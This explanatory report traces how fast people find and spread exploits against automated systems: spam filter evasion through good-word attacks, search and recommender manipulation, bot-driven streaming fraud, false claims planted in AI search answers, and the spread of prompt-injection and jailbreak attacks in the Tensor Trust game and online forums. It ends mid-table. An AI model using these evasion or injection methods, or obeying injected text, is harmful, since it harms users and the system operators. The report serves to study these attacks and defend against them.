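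Prosecutions mostly involve traders who repeated the same pattern often enough for somebody to notice. Veiby's 42 charged instances came about three days apart on average. A trader who used the same method once a month might never have been noticed. After the acquittal, Larsen said he was still beating trading algorithms, according to AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*. The court record does not include those exploits.

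Public ledgers record many of the cases that prosecutors miss, but they can make discovery look faster than it was. The *Post mortem*'s timeline of the Peraire-Bueno exploit begins when a validator was registered, 17 days before the money moved. Only the indictment describes the months of work that allegedly came before. Without it, an observer could easily have concluded that two people found and prepared a $25 million exploit in less than three weeks.

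## How quickly do spammers get past a filter?

A spammer who finds a way past an email filter has as much reason as a trader to keep it secret, but is less able to. The spammer profits only by getting a very large number of messages through, and each one gives the filter's owner an example to learn from. Spam has therefore left a much fuller record than trading. Public archives hold millions of messages, and researchers can follow a trick from its first appearance until spammers abandon it. The archives don't show how many attempts a spammer made before something worked. The best evidence on that comes from researchers who attacked filters themselves in 2004 and 2005.

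### How a filter scores a message

A statistical filter learns from examples how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. The most popular kind at the time, called naive Bayes, treats every word as a separate piece of evidence and adds the evidence up:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + the sum, over the words in the message, of log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

P(spam) is the share of all mail that is spam, and P(word | spam) is the share of spam that contains the word. The filter blocks any message whose score reaches a threshold.

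In this invented example, half of all mail is spam, so the first term is zero. The logarithms are base 2, so each extra point doubles the odds that the message is spam. The filter blocks messages that score 4 or more, which means odds of at least 16 to 1.

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| refinance | 8% | 0.5% | +4 |
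| free | 24% | 6% | +2 |
| click | 20% | 5% | +2 |
| meeting | 2% | 8% | −2 |
| attached | 2% | 8% | −2 |
| Thursday | 3% | 6% | −1 |

A message with only the first three words scores 8, or odds of 256 to 1, and the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds the other three words, the score falls to 3, or 8 to 1, and the message gets through with its sales pitch unchanged. The filter ignores word order and meaning, so the spammer can put the innocent words in a meaningless list at the bottom.

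Graham (2003) writes in *So Far, So Good* that spammers can get past such a filter only by adding more good words or using fewer bad ones. Spammers were trying both, but Graham's own filter still caught more than 99.7% of spam. He had argued the year before that the most innocent words in anyone's mail are the names of friends and terms from work, which a spammer has no way of knowing. This is a good defence for a filter that each person trains on their own mail, but a weaker one for a large email provider that uses one filter for everybody.

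### How many words and test messages it took

Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, describes two attacks on the spam filter POPFile that he had presented in 2004. When he added random words and got no feedback, only 0.04% of the messages reached the inbox. He then put a web bug (a remote image that shows the sender when somebody has opened the message) in each message and used the results to train a second filter to recognise which words helped. After 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam past the filter.

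The same year, Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tried adding common English words instead. They made 1,000 versions of one short spam message for each number of added words. With 50 added words, the filter SpamBayes, which sorts mail into spam, legitimate and unsure, accepted none of the versions as legitimate but was unsure about 984. With 100 words, it accepted 943. Another filter, CRM114, made no mistakes, however many words were added.

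These counts depend heavily on the details of the test. When Meyer (2004) reran it in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, the filter accepted 319 of 1,000 versions with only 50 added words. But Meyer's original message needed less disguise, because its spam score was 0.93 before any words were added, compared with 1.0 in the first test. Graham-Cumming also mentions the criticism that Wittel and Wu's messages had very little header information, which most real filters use.

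In 2005, Lowd and Meek reported a larger test in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. The maximum entropy filter also adds up points for each word, but its training sets the points to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible.

An attacker with no access to the filter can look for words that are common in news articles or other public texts but rare in spam. An attacker with an account behind the filter can do better by taking a message that the filter only just blocks, adding one word at a time and seeing which versions get through. With many more test messages, he can also learn which words help most. The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

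| Method | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing public texts | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Testing for good words | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Testing for the best words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam in ordinary use, but it was much easier to beat by testing because it gave some words very large scores. Accuracy on ordinary mail is therefore a poor guide to how well a filter will resist an attacker.

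At 100 test messages an hour, the shorter search against naive Bayes would take a little over a day and the longer one nearly four weeks, though a spammer could run many tests at once. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million past a filter, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. Large providers are therefore more attractive targets.

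### What retraining does

Retraining works because a word stops helping spammers once they use it often. In the invented example, if "meeting" comes to appear in 8% of spam, it is worth no points, so the disguised message's score goes back up to 5 and the filter blocks it.

Lowd and Meek's attacks cut the amount of spam that two filters blocked by 63% to 99.9%. They then retrained the filters on 5,000 more messages, in which the spam contained the attack words. Both filters again blocked about as much spam as before the attack, whether or not the spam was disguised.

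But the experiment didn't let the spammer respond to the retrained filter. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that owners can retrain a filter faster than spammers can find new words. KataGo's patches also stopped the attacks they were aimed at, but retrained attackers still beat the patched networks. The spam experiment is good evidence that retraining defeats a particular list of words, but it doesn't show that the next list takes longer to find.

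Email providers came to retrain their filters much more often. Microsoft trained its first filter on mail that 20 users had labelled by hand, then left it unchanged for many months. Hotmail later asked more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message. In *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, Zdziarski (2008) complained that machine learning, which many people had expected to solve the problem, had "degenerated" into a cat and mouse game.

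Retraining also gives outsiders some influence over what the filter learns. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues found that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make a filter unusable, because spam full of ordinary words teaches it to block legitimate mail. Manipulating the training to get more spam delivered can be far less practical. Graham-Cumming flooded a filter with messages containing nonsense words, and although it retrained itself on every message, he needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spams through.

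### How long tricks last in real mail

SpamAssassin, a free filter, has hundreds of rules that each detect a particular trick, such as a misspelling of "Viagra". Researchers can run these rules over an archive of old spam to see when each trick appeared and disappeared.

In a 2006 study using 495 rules, Calton Pu and Steve Webb classed 48% of spammers' tricks as extinct by the end of the study, 13% as still in steady use, and 39% as following no simple pattern. *Spam Construction Trends*, by Irwin and Friedman, reports these figures and repeats the study on 169,274 messages collected between 2003 and 2007. Irwin and Friedman classed 51% of the tricks as extinct, 31% as in steady use, and 18% as following no simple pattern. Pu and Webb hadn't published their exact definitions, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own, which also classed a trick as extinct if it hardly ever appeared. The close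 agreement on extinction may therefore be partly luck.

Neither set of percentages shows whether filters caused the extinctions. Guerra, Guedes and colleagues investigated this in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* by running six SpamAssassin releases, dated 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million messages. Most tricks became rarer after a release began to detect them. The share of spam with fake Outlook message numbers fell from 23% to 1%, and the share with subject lines in capitals fell from 13% to 1%. But the share with illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5%.

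Spammers seem to have reacted within about a year. The January 2007 release was the best match for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Some of that drop would probably have happened even if spammers had not reacted, because the rules targeted whatever was common when they were written, and a trick can go out of fashion without any help from a filter. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* found that many words in the spam of 2002 came in short bursts. In April 2003, advertisements for playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted" flooded inboxes and quickly died away.

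In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail disguised letters as HTML codes, which a browser turns back into ordinary text. Hotmail began to detect this, and by 2004 the trick had practically disappeared. Meanwhile, the share of spam that split words with hidden tags, a trick that was harder to detect, rose from 7% to 15%. Spammers adapted to some new filtering methods within a week of their introduction, even though those methods had worked well on years of old mail.

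Spammers who hid their text in pictures kept changing their methods as email providers adapted. Kaspersky, a security company, called graphical methods the distinguishing feature of spam in 2006. Spammers first linked to pictures on the web, and many email providers blocked those. The spammers then put the pictures inside the messages, and providers began comparing them with known spam images. Spammers responded by making each copy slightly different.

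Many spammers didn't adapt at all. Guerra and colleagues found that 41% of the messages in the archive belonged to a group that was easy to detect. Even the oldest release of the filter caught these messages more than half the time, and the newest releases nearly always did. About a fifth of spam in 2010 was still of this kind, perhaps because its senders used old software or believed the tricks still worked. So the first spammer may get past a new filter within days, while others keep sending messages that it easily catches. An owner who looks only at how much spam is blocked in total could easily miss the first exploit.

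### Keeping spammers in the dark

A spammer can't improve a message without knowing whether the last one arrived. Spammers can learn this from web bugs or from the receiving server's error messages. Graham-Cumming recommended cutting off all such feedback, which would have stopped his own successful attack. Large providers can't do this completely, because anyone can open an account. Spammers opened Hotmail accounts, sent themselves test messages until they understood how to beat the filter, and kept checking those accounts during the mass mailing.

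Lowd and Meek point out that if a filter gives some wrong answers on purpose, a spammer can get around this by repeating each test. If the filter answers wrongly at random 20% of the time, a spammer who sends every test message nine times and goes with the majority will be right about 98% of the time. The shorter search against naive Bayes would then take about 28,000 messages instead of 3,083. That is a real burden on the spammer, but to impose it the filter's owner has to misfile a fifth of the mail.

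*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes a better way that Facebook found to hide its response. If the system flagged an account for suspected phishing (sending messages that try to steal people's passwords), it could hide the messages from everyone but the sender. A spammer who checked his own account would think they had been delivered.

Stein and colleagues divide each attack into four phases. In the first, nobody has noticed the attack, and in the second, the company has noticed it but is still preparing a response. In the third, the response works, and in the fourth, the attacker has realised this and is changing the attack. The company tries to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the last two. In one phishing attack, the system detected the problem in hour 8 and began returning stolen accounts to their owners, which reduced the number of messages. Stein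 and colleagues give no typical time for attackers to respond, but say that the last two phases can be short.

Delaying a block makes it harder for an attacker to work out which message gave him away, but a phishing attack can compromise more accounts every hour in the meantime. Stein and colleagues strongly preferred speed. They would rather wrongly block 2% of legitimate activity today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than 1% tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. Facebook also set up a team in early 2011 to respond to the most urgent attacks, according to its *My first year fighting spam*.

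To make the last phase longer, Facebook looked for features that were hard for spammers to change. Spammers could easily reword a message, but to get around checks on their network addresses they needed botnets (networks of hijacked computers) or other ways to hide where they were.

Language models have probably widened this difference. Lowd and Meek suggested in 2005 that a spammer could use one to turn a list of good words into plausible sentences, and current models can do this easily. They can also write a different message for each recipient, which makes copies harder to recognise. But a well-written message from a blocked address still won't arrive. The studies of filters and archives described above predate these models, so they don't show how much faster spammers can now adapt.

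### When a trick disappears but spam does not

Spam can increase even as filters drive individual tricks out of use. Filters eliminated many tricks between 2003 and 2008, but *Report Says Spam Arms Race Escalating* quotes an estimate that spammers sent 10 trillion messages in 2003 and 53 trillion in 2008. A trick whose share of spam halved over that period would still have appeared in more than two and a half times as many messages in 2008 as in 2003.

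The amount of spam can also fall sharply without any improvement in filters. In November 2008, McColo, a network that carried much of the world's spam, went offline. Spam dropped by 70%, according to Google's *2008* (2009), which used data from a company filtering service. A product manager at the security company IronPort reported a smaller drop, from 200 billion messages a day to between 100 and 120 billion. Spammers had lost their means of sending mail, but their ways of getting past filters worked as well as before. They began to recover in less than a month, and volume soon rose to 140 or 150 billion messages a day.

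## How do people work out what a ranking or recommendation system rewards?

Search engines, social networks and music services use ranking and recommendation systems to choose what to show first or suggest next. Someone trying to exploit one wants a higher position, more views or more income. These results vary by degree, so they are usually harder to interpret than a spammer's, whose message either reaches the inbox or doesn't. If a web page moves from ninth place to fourth, its owner can't be sure why, because the company keeps its rules secret and changes them often, and competitors are changing their own pages at the same time.

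Discovery time is hard to define here because there is seldom a first moment when the system fails. It is usually easier to measure how soon a manipulated item gains an advantage and how long the advantage lasts.

### Folk theories and chance

People whose income depends on an algorithm develop folk theories about it, which are explanations they piece together from their own results and other people's stories. Some of these theories are probably right, but results change so much on their own that experience is a poor test of them. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) repeated its Google searches after five months and found that, on average, only 35.7% of the pages from the first round still appeared. A site owner whose page dropped out after a rewrite might blame the rewrite, although most of the other pages had dropped out too.

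Sharing results can make the problem worse. Suppose 1,000 people start posting their videos at 6 p.m., and the change has no effect, so each video is equally likely to do better or worse than usual. About 31 people will see their first five videos all do better than usual. If those 31 recommend the new hour and the others say nothing, the theory will look well supported.

A proper test needs a comparison. The owner of 200 similar pages could rewrite 100 of them, chosen at random, and see whether they did better than the rest. Companies can interfere with such tests too. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade-press reports that since September 2026 Google has been sending altered results to suspected rank trackers, the programs that marketing firms use to record where pages appear. One tracker found altered results on 8% of its pages, and another company put the figure at 5% to 20%,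 depending on the provider. People who rely on these results may draw the wrong conclusions, as may Facebook users who can still see their own blocked messages when nobody else can.

### A year of search spam

Designing a page so that it ranks higher is called search engine optimisation, or SEO. Search engines allow much of it. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) values the industry at $80 billion and cites a study in which at least 58% of more than 250,000 search results were optimised.

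Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, studied how search engines and SEO competed over about a year. They used 7,392 queries, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", that attract affiliate marketing, in which a website earns a commission when a reader follows its link to a shop. They collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. The first collection was on 24 August 2022, and the rest were about every two weeks from 26 October 2022 to 19 September 2023. Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking system in that time.

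Affiliate links appeared on 29% of the pages from Startpage and more than 40% of those from the other two search engines. For the same queries, 18% of the results from a simple research search engine, which few people have reason to manipulate, had affiliate links. That is a fairer baseline than the 2.35% found in a large general collection of web pages, because searches for product reviews turn up more shopping links than usual.

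Google's updates removed many spam sites, either immediately or within the two weeks that an update usually took to roll out. Affiliate pages then slowly regained ground, and Bevendorff and colleagues call the effects of the updates "mostly short-lived", though they don't give a typical recovery time. The number of affiliate links on the most heavily monetised pages dropped after updates in September, February and April, which left about five months for the first recovery and seven weeks for the second. An update in late August may have contributed to the September drop, because both updates fell in the nine-week gap between the first two collections.

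Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the study than at the start. Bing's worst pages improved much more, with almost 70% fewer affiliate links in August 2023 than in February, although the researchers couldn't tell whether Bing had done this deliberately. The text on the pages became more repetitive in all three search engines.

A typical spam site started out looking like a genuine review site, then switched to mass-produced lists copied from Amazon. Most of the spam sites the researchers identified were defunct by the end, but their owners may have stayed in business, just as spammers can abandon a trick against email filters and keep sending spam.

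The study also found that the number of affiliate links on a page was almost useless for predicting where that page would rank, even though pages in higher positions had more links on average and the correlation between position and the average number of links was −0.99. A site owner looking at those averages could easily but wrongly conclude that adding links improves a page's position. Higher pages may have more links because the people who earn most from links also put the most work into everything else that affects ranking.

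*Google Search Spam Updates Use AI To Find AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google has released spam updates more often in 2026, which Google attributes to the growing amount of new content. Google also uses AI to find more of the spam. More frequent updates should leave spammers less time to profit from each site, but nobody seems to have repeated the 2022–23 measurements to check.

### When adapting becomes manipulation

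Many people change their work to suit an algorithm without exploiting it. A video maker who shortens her introductions because viewers leave during long ones is doing what the system's owner wants to reward. She would be exploiting the system if she bought 10,000 fake views and benefited from its failure to discount them. Google prohibits techniques that deceive users or manipulate its systems into featuring content prominently.

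One test is whether a change would still be useful to the audience if there were no ranking system. A clear heading would still help readers, but a network of websites that exist only to link to one another would have no use. Many cases are harder to judge. Two of the researchers on the search study independently sorted the most common websites into seven categories and agreed 76% of the time. They disagreed five times about whether a site was spam or a low-effort "review farm", and seven times about whether it was a review farm or a magazine. Some respected magazines now also publish cheaply made product lists, so estimates of how much search spam there is depend partly on who classifies the sites.

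### Engagement groups and bought popularity

Social networks tend to promote posts that are already popular, because they treat popularity as a sign of quality. *Manipulating Twitter Through Deletions* (2022) points out that this encourages people to inflate their likes, shares and follower counts. They don't need to know the exact formula to do this, only that these numbers affect which posts get promoted.

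One method is to form an engagement group, or pod, whose members agree to like and comment on one another's posts. *Influencer Cartels* (2024) documents Instagram pods organised through the messaging service Telegram. In one of its examples, Instagram suggested a post to a viewer who did not follow the account that published it, apparently in part because someone the viewer did follow had liked it. A like from one pod member can therefore put a post in front of that member's followers. The example shows how pods can work without fake accounts, though not how much extra reach they produce.

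Other people buy engagement. *DarkGram* (2024) examined 3,342 posts from 68 Telegram channels that advertise it, and found 4,051 websites offering to raise engagement numbers on 51 platforms. With so many sellers, buyers don't need to work out for themselves what a system rewards. The sellers post "proofs" that their customers' follower counts have gone up, but these are weak evidence of an exploit, because a seller can deliver 5,000 fake followers without the ranking system showing the customer's posts to more people.

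### Seven years of imaginary listeners

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, could measure success more directly, because music streaming services paid him for every play. Each service shares part of its revenue among rights holders according to how often people play their songs. Smith knew this rule, but he had to find out how many fake plays he could generate without being cut off.

According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), Smith bought hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs from a co-conspirator and had bots play them. He used up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time (Compton, 2026, *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*). He needed so many songs to avoid alerting the streaming services (Fortune, 2024). At one stage his accounts played about 661,000 songs a day. That many plays of one song would have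 been conspicuous, but spread across 200,000 songs it comes to about three plays each. The plays earned about $1.2 million a year, or half a cent each. In one month of 2023 the bots produced 80.9 million plays, about four times the rate of 661,000 a day, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026).

The scheme began in about 2017. A music distributor flagged Smith's plays as abuse in March 2018 and warned him that October that it would remove his music, according to Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026). Smith called the accusation "absolutely wrong and crazy" and kept collecting royalties until 2024, for a total of $8,091,843.64. People also noticed the exploit of the share-pricing program in Oslo long before anyone stopped it.

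Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud on 19 March 2026, and on 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). He also agreed to return the $8 million. *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) reports that prosecutors had asked for closer to four years, and that his was the first American conviction for streaming fraud. The prosecutor stressed that Smith had lied when the services questioned him, whereas the Peraire-Buenos had sent their false data only to a program. As with the trading cases, smaller schemes are less likely to reach court, so seven years may not be typical.

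### How few playlists it takes

Users can also influence a recommendation system with real accounts and real playlists. In 2023, Moritz Hardt and colleagues set out a theory of this, which they called algorithmic collective action. A group of users agrees on a change to its own data, so that a model trained on everybody's data will learn what the group wants. In their experiments, the group got a model to associate a chosen signal with a chosen label. Music fans already try something similar. *Sync or Sink* (2025) cites a report that when Taylor Swift released a new recording of her album *Fearless*, her fans shared tips on making the old version disappear.

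Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, measured how large such a group needs to be. They used a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed to all its users, which recommends songs to follow those already in a playlist. They trained it on 980,000 playlists made by American Spotify users, after adding one new song to a small share of them. Then they counted how often the model recommended the song for other people's playlists. Their main measure was

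amplification = share of other playlists for which the model recommends the song / share of training playlists that contain it.

If fans add a song to 0.1% of the training playlists and the model recommends it for 0.5% of the others, the amplification is 5.

The best method for a small group was to find the rarest song in each playlist and insert the new song right after it. The model's training data contains very few examples of what follows a rare song, so one more can make a large difference. Groups with more than about 0.1% of the playlists could also insert the new song just before a song that was popular among their members. This concentrates their effort where the model would normally recommend the popular song.

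| Share of playlists in the group | Number of playlists | Where members put the song | Amplification | Share of other playlists that get the recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02% | 200 | After a rare song | 22.8 | 0.5% |
| 0.02% | 200 | At random | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | After a rare song | 16.4 | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | At random | 3.4 | 0.3% |
| 0.2% | 2,000 | After a rare song | 10.7 | 2.1% |
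| 0.2% | 2,000 | At random | 4.3 | 0.9% |
| 2% | 20,000 | Before a popular song | About 10 | About 20% |

The last column follows from the others. A group with as few as 60 playlists could reach an amplification of up to 25, but a small group still gets few recommendations in total because it starts from a small share.

The results also show why folk theories need testing. In this model, putting a song first in a playlist gave an amplification of zero at all three group sizes tested, as did putting it second, fourth or sixth, although a fan might reasonably expect first place to help the most.

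The group needs to know which songs are rare, but it doesn't need access to the model. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner estimated rarity from play counts on Spotify's website. A group with 1% of the playlists achieved more than 85% of the effect it would have had with perfect information, and a group with 0.1% achieved about half. The counts were from 2024 and the playlists from 2010 to 2017, so more recent data would probably work better.

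The experiment ran offline, with no streaming service trying to prevent it. The strategies also came from researchers who understood how such models learn, so the experiment doesn't show how long fans would take to find them. It suggests that fans could use them quickly once someone published instructions, since each member only has to insert one song. Some people might leave the work to others, a common problem in collective action that also affects these groups, according to *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025).

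Listeners lose little if fans use the method to help an unknown musician. Even when the group controlled more than 3% of the playlists, fewer than 15% of the new song's recommendations displaced a song the listener would have found relevant. But Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that one person with many playlists could use the method for private gain, and that stars could use it to become more dominant. The data would look much the same in each case, so a service could have trouble stopping one use without stopping the others.

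### Planting answers in AI search

Search engines and chatbots increasingly answer questions directly, using text they find on the web, which gives people a new reason to publish misleading pages. PPC Land reports that by May 2025, about a year after Google introduced AI Overviews, marketers had noticed that these summaries were citing lists in which companies ranked themselves first. The discovery therefore took about a year at most.

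In February 2026, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested how quickly false claims on a web page would appear in AI systems' answers. He published a page on his own website titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", ranking himself first and citing a fictitious championship in South Dakota. Within 24 hours, both Google and ChatGPT were repeating his claims, he says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* reports that the work took about 20 minutes. It adds that Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claims, though Claude may just have been slower to pick them up. This was not a prompt injection, because the page gave the models no instructions.

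Germain chose an easy target, because almost nobody searches for hot-dog-eating journalists and no other page contradicted his. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to displace him with a page about her own contest, and failed. Germain thought this was mainly because several other pages, including his BBC article, now mentioned his claim. Replacing an established answer may be much harder than supplying the only one. But companies have also influenced answers about products that people do search for. Germain found an AI answer that repeated a brand's false claim that its cannabis gummies had no side effects, and others that drew on promotional material for hair transplant clinics and retirement investments.

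Google and OpenAI told Germain they knew about the problem and were working on it. After his story appeared, Gizmodo found that Google's summary no longer named him and that ChatGPT, when pressed, described the claim as misinformation. The companies may have patched their systems, or the systems may have retrieved news coverage of the hoax. Any repair did not cover another of Germain's inventions, a group of traffic police officers who were champions at hula-hooping. When his Scientific American interviewer searched for the officers, Google's summary presented them as real.

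In May 2026, a year after marketers had described the problem, Google expanded its written definition of spam to include attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine, as Gizmodo reported. The policy is harder to enforce than to write, because a company can sincerely put its own product at the top of a list of the best accounting software. In October, Google's John Mueller advised website owners against using such lists to rank well in AI search, because Google's systems would eventually catch up (Schwartz, 2026, *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*). Until then, a company that can plant a claim within a day may still find it worth doing.

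## How fast do tricks against language models spread among users?

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are usually ordinary text, so people can share them by copying and pasting. By contrast, the ten-win strategy against OpenAI Five needed five skilled players, and even the ring trap in Go takes practice. But it is hard to measure how fast this text spreads, because conversations with chatbots are private and people who find a useful trick don't always announce it. The best record comes from an online game that saved every attack its players made over eight months. Other evidence comes from archives of jailbreaks posted in online communities and a few trials in which people tried to persuade an AI shopkeeper to give up its money.

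### A game that kept every attack

Researchers studying prompt injection released a game called Tensor Trust in 2023. Each player has a virtual bank account guarded by a language model. The player writes an opening instruction, a secret access code and a closing instruction, and the model is supposed to reply "access granted" only to someone who enters the code. Another player can try to rob the account by submitting text, which the game places between the two instructions. If the model's entire reply is "access granted", the attacker takes 10% of the balance, or 5% if the defender hasn't written a closing instruction. If the attack fails, the defender earns a small reward.

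Every account has an attack history, which shows its owner the full text of each attack, the model's reply and any money lost. The designers wanted it to help players repair their defences, and they expected some players to reuse the attacks. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measured how often players did each, using all 563,349 attacks recorded between 17 June 2023 and 17 February 2024. Players made about 416,000 of these attacks against other players, and the rest as tests on their own defences or in a practice area. Of the attacks against other players, 7.9% succeeded.

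The models were from 2023, mostly GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the success rates are weak evidence about current systems. There is less reason to think that robbed players have become more or less likely to copy the attack and use it on somebody else, since that depends on people rather than models. It could still change if newer models resist copied attacks better, because copying would then work less often and fewer people would bother.

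### What robbed players did with the text

Chen and colleagues compared each attack a player received with up to five that the player had not received. Other players had sent the comparison attacks in the previous 24 hours to accounts guarded by the same model, with balances in the same range. They chose this method because counting how often players used attacks they had received would be misleading on its own. Active players both receive and make more attacks, and a popular text can reach someone through a forum as easily as through the attack history. Each comparison is between texts for the same player at the same moment, so differences in skill or activity between players can't explain the result.

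When an attack broke into a player's account, the player used it against someone else within a week 10.0% of the time, compared with 0.03% for the matched texts. The gap was between 8.8 and 10.0 percentage points, depending on the adjustments for each text's popularity and for differences between texts. Of the reuse that happened within two weeks, 81% came in the first day.

| What happened when the player received the attack | Number of attacks | Share reused within a week | Approximate number reused |
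| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It succeeded | 13,839 | 10.0% | 1,380 |
| It failed, but the reply revealed the access code | 7,164 | 7.4% | 530 |
| It failed, but the reply began with "access granted" | 9,621 | 1.0% | 100 |
| It failed in any other way | 215,205 | 0.72% | 1,550 |
| The player did not receive it (matched texts) | 1,220,305 | 0.03% | 400 |

The last column follows from the two before it. Failed attacks make up a large part of the reuse because there were so many of them. But when Chen and colleagues compared the same text in both situations and allowed for its popularity, receiving a failed attack did not make a player more likely to use it. Many of the players who reused failed attacks may have found the text elsewhere.

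Players paid more attention to whether an attack made money than to how the model's reply looked. In the third row of the table, the model started by granting access and then kept talking, so the game counted the attack as a failure. A research assistant who didn't know the study's purpose judged that 98% of a sample of these replies granted access at least partly, yet players hardly ever reused the attack texts. They were much more likely to reuse attacks that revealed the access code. They reused 9.5% of these when the attacker came back within an hour and used the code to steal money, and 3.0% when the attacker didn't.

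In 61% of cases, the victim attacked nobody in the following week. Players who had made no attacks in the week before were only 0.4 percentage points more likely to reuse a successful attack than a failed one, while for players who had made at least 50, the difference was 17.4 points. Of the 3,244 people who attacked others, only six made their first attack with a text that had been used against them. The attack history therefore gave frequent attackers better texts to use but led almost nobody to start attacking.

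Of the 18,817 successful break-ins for which Chen and colleagues traced the text, 23.2% used a text that the attacker had received before ever using it. These texts succeeded 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for texts that the attacker was the first to use, many of which were presumably experiments. Some texts passed from victim to victim, through as many as seven players. Revenge explains only part of this reuse, because in two-thirds of cases the player used the text only against people other than its sender.

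These results don't prove that players learned the attacks from their histories, because the records don't show whether anyone opened them. Victims used texts the attacker had never sent them no more often than the matched texts, which suggests that they weren't picking up the attacks from a shared chat group. Repeated attacks between the same players are a more serious concern. The difference between received and matched attacks fell from 8.8 to 5.4 points when Chen and colleagues left out pairs of players who had each attacked the other at least five times, so some of the fastest copying may have come from feuds between regular players.

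### Repairs to one account at a time

The attack history also prompted repairs. Chen and colleagues grouped near-identical texts into families and counted only the first time each family beat a given player, which gave 12,531 break-ins. After 27% of these, the beaten player was active in the game within a week. The table shows how those players responded, with the share for all break-ins in the last column.

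| Owner's response | Within an hour | Within a day | Within a week | Within a week, all break-ins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed the defence | 32% | 62% | 78% | 21% |
| Tested the attack on their own defence | 20% | 37% | 42% | 12% |
| Used the attack on somebody else | 15% | 37% | 45% | 12% |

The 78% figure is therefore accurate for people who were still playing, but most broken accounts were not fixed. Some returning owners would probably have changed their defences anyway. The same player was only 3.3 percentage points more likely to change their defences within a day of a break-in than within a day of a failed attack, though a failed attack can also prompt repairs.

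The changes did help. Before a change, later attacks from the same family succeeded against the victim 52% of the time, and afterwards they succeeded 22% of the time. Against other players, the same families succeeded 25% of the time before and 26% after. The effect of the repair is the change for the victim minus the change for everybody else, or

(22 − 52) − (26 − 25) = −31 percentage points.

This overstates the precision of the data, because the attacks before and after the change mostly come from different break-ins. Chen and colleagues made a stricter comparison using only the 203 break-ins in which the family had attacked both the victim and other players before and after the change. They found a drop of 24.5 points (95% confidence interval 13.3 to 36.2).

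Repairs worked best against exact copies. The success rate fell by 47.4 points for identical text, but by only 16.5 points when the researchers defined a family more loosely to include texts that attackers had altered more. Identical text still worked 36% of the time after a repair.

Each player in Tensor Trust had to repair their own account, so an attacker whose text stopped working on one player could try it on the next. The developer of a commercial chatbot can block a jailbreak for all users with a single repair. But the developer first has to notice the jailbreak and find a repair that works, which can take much longer than the few hours that Tensor Trust players needed to copy an attack.

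### Jailbreaks posted online

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreaks that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, mostly on Reddit, Discord and websites for exchanging prompts. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 79% of which posted only one. But 28 accounts kept posting and refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and the most active of them shared 36 over about 250 days. Commenters often discussed whether a jailbreak worked at all, so a new reader could not assume that a shared one did.

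The best-known family of jailbreaks in the collection first appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, 39 days after ChatGPT's release. People may have found similar jailbreaks sooner, because the collection contains very few posts from December. Variants had spread to other forums by 9 February. On average, a family reached the prompt-sharing websites 23 days after it first appeared on Reddit or Discord. One family took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to get to Reddit, because people on Discord asked each other to keep it off public sites, where it might be detected.

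These delays are far longer than the day or so in Tensor Trust, but the two measures are different. The game automatically sent victims the attack, with proof that it worked. A jailbreak in a private chat group stays there until somebody posts it elsewhere, though a reader may have pasted it into a chatbot within minutes.

Shen and colleagues also tested how well the jailbreaks worked on three versions of GPT-3.5. They used 390 questions that broke OpenAI's rules, on subjects such as fraud, malware and legal advice, and asked each one five times. They took 55 jailbreaks from the eleven largest families and 129 from the smaller ones.

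| Share of forbidden questions answered | March 2023 version | June 2023 version | November 2023 version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With no jailbreak | 41.0% | 41.3% | 41.6% |
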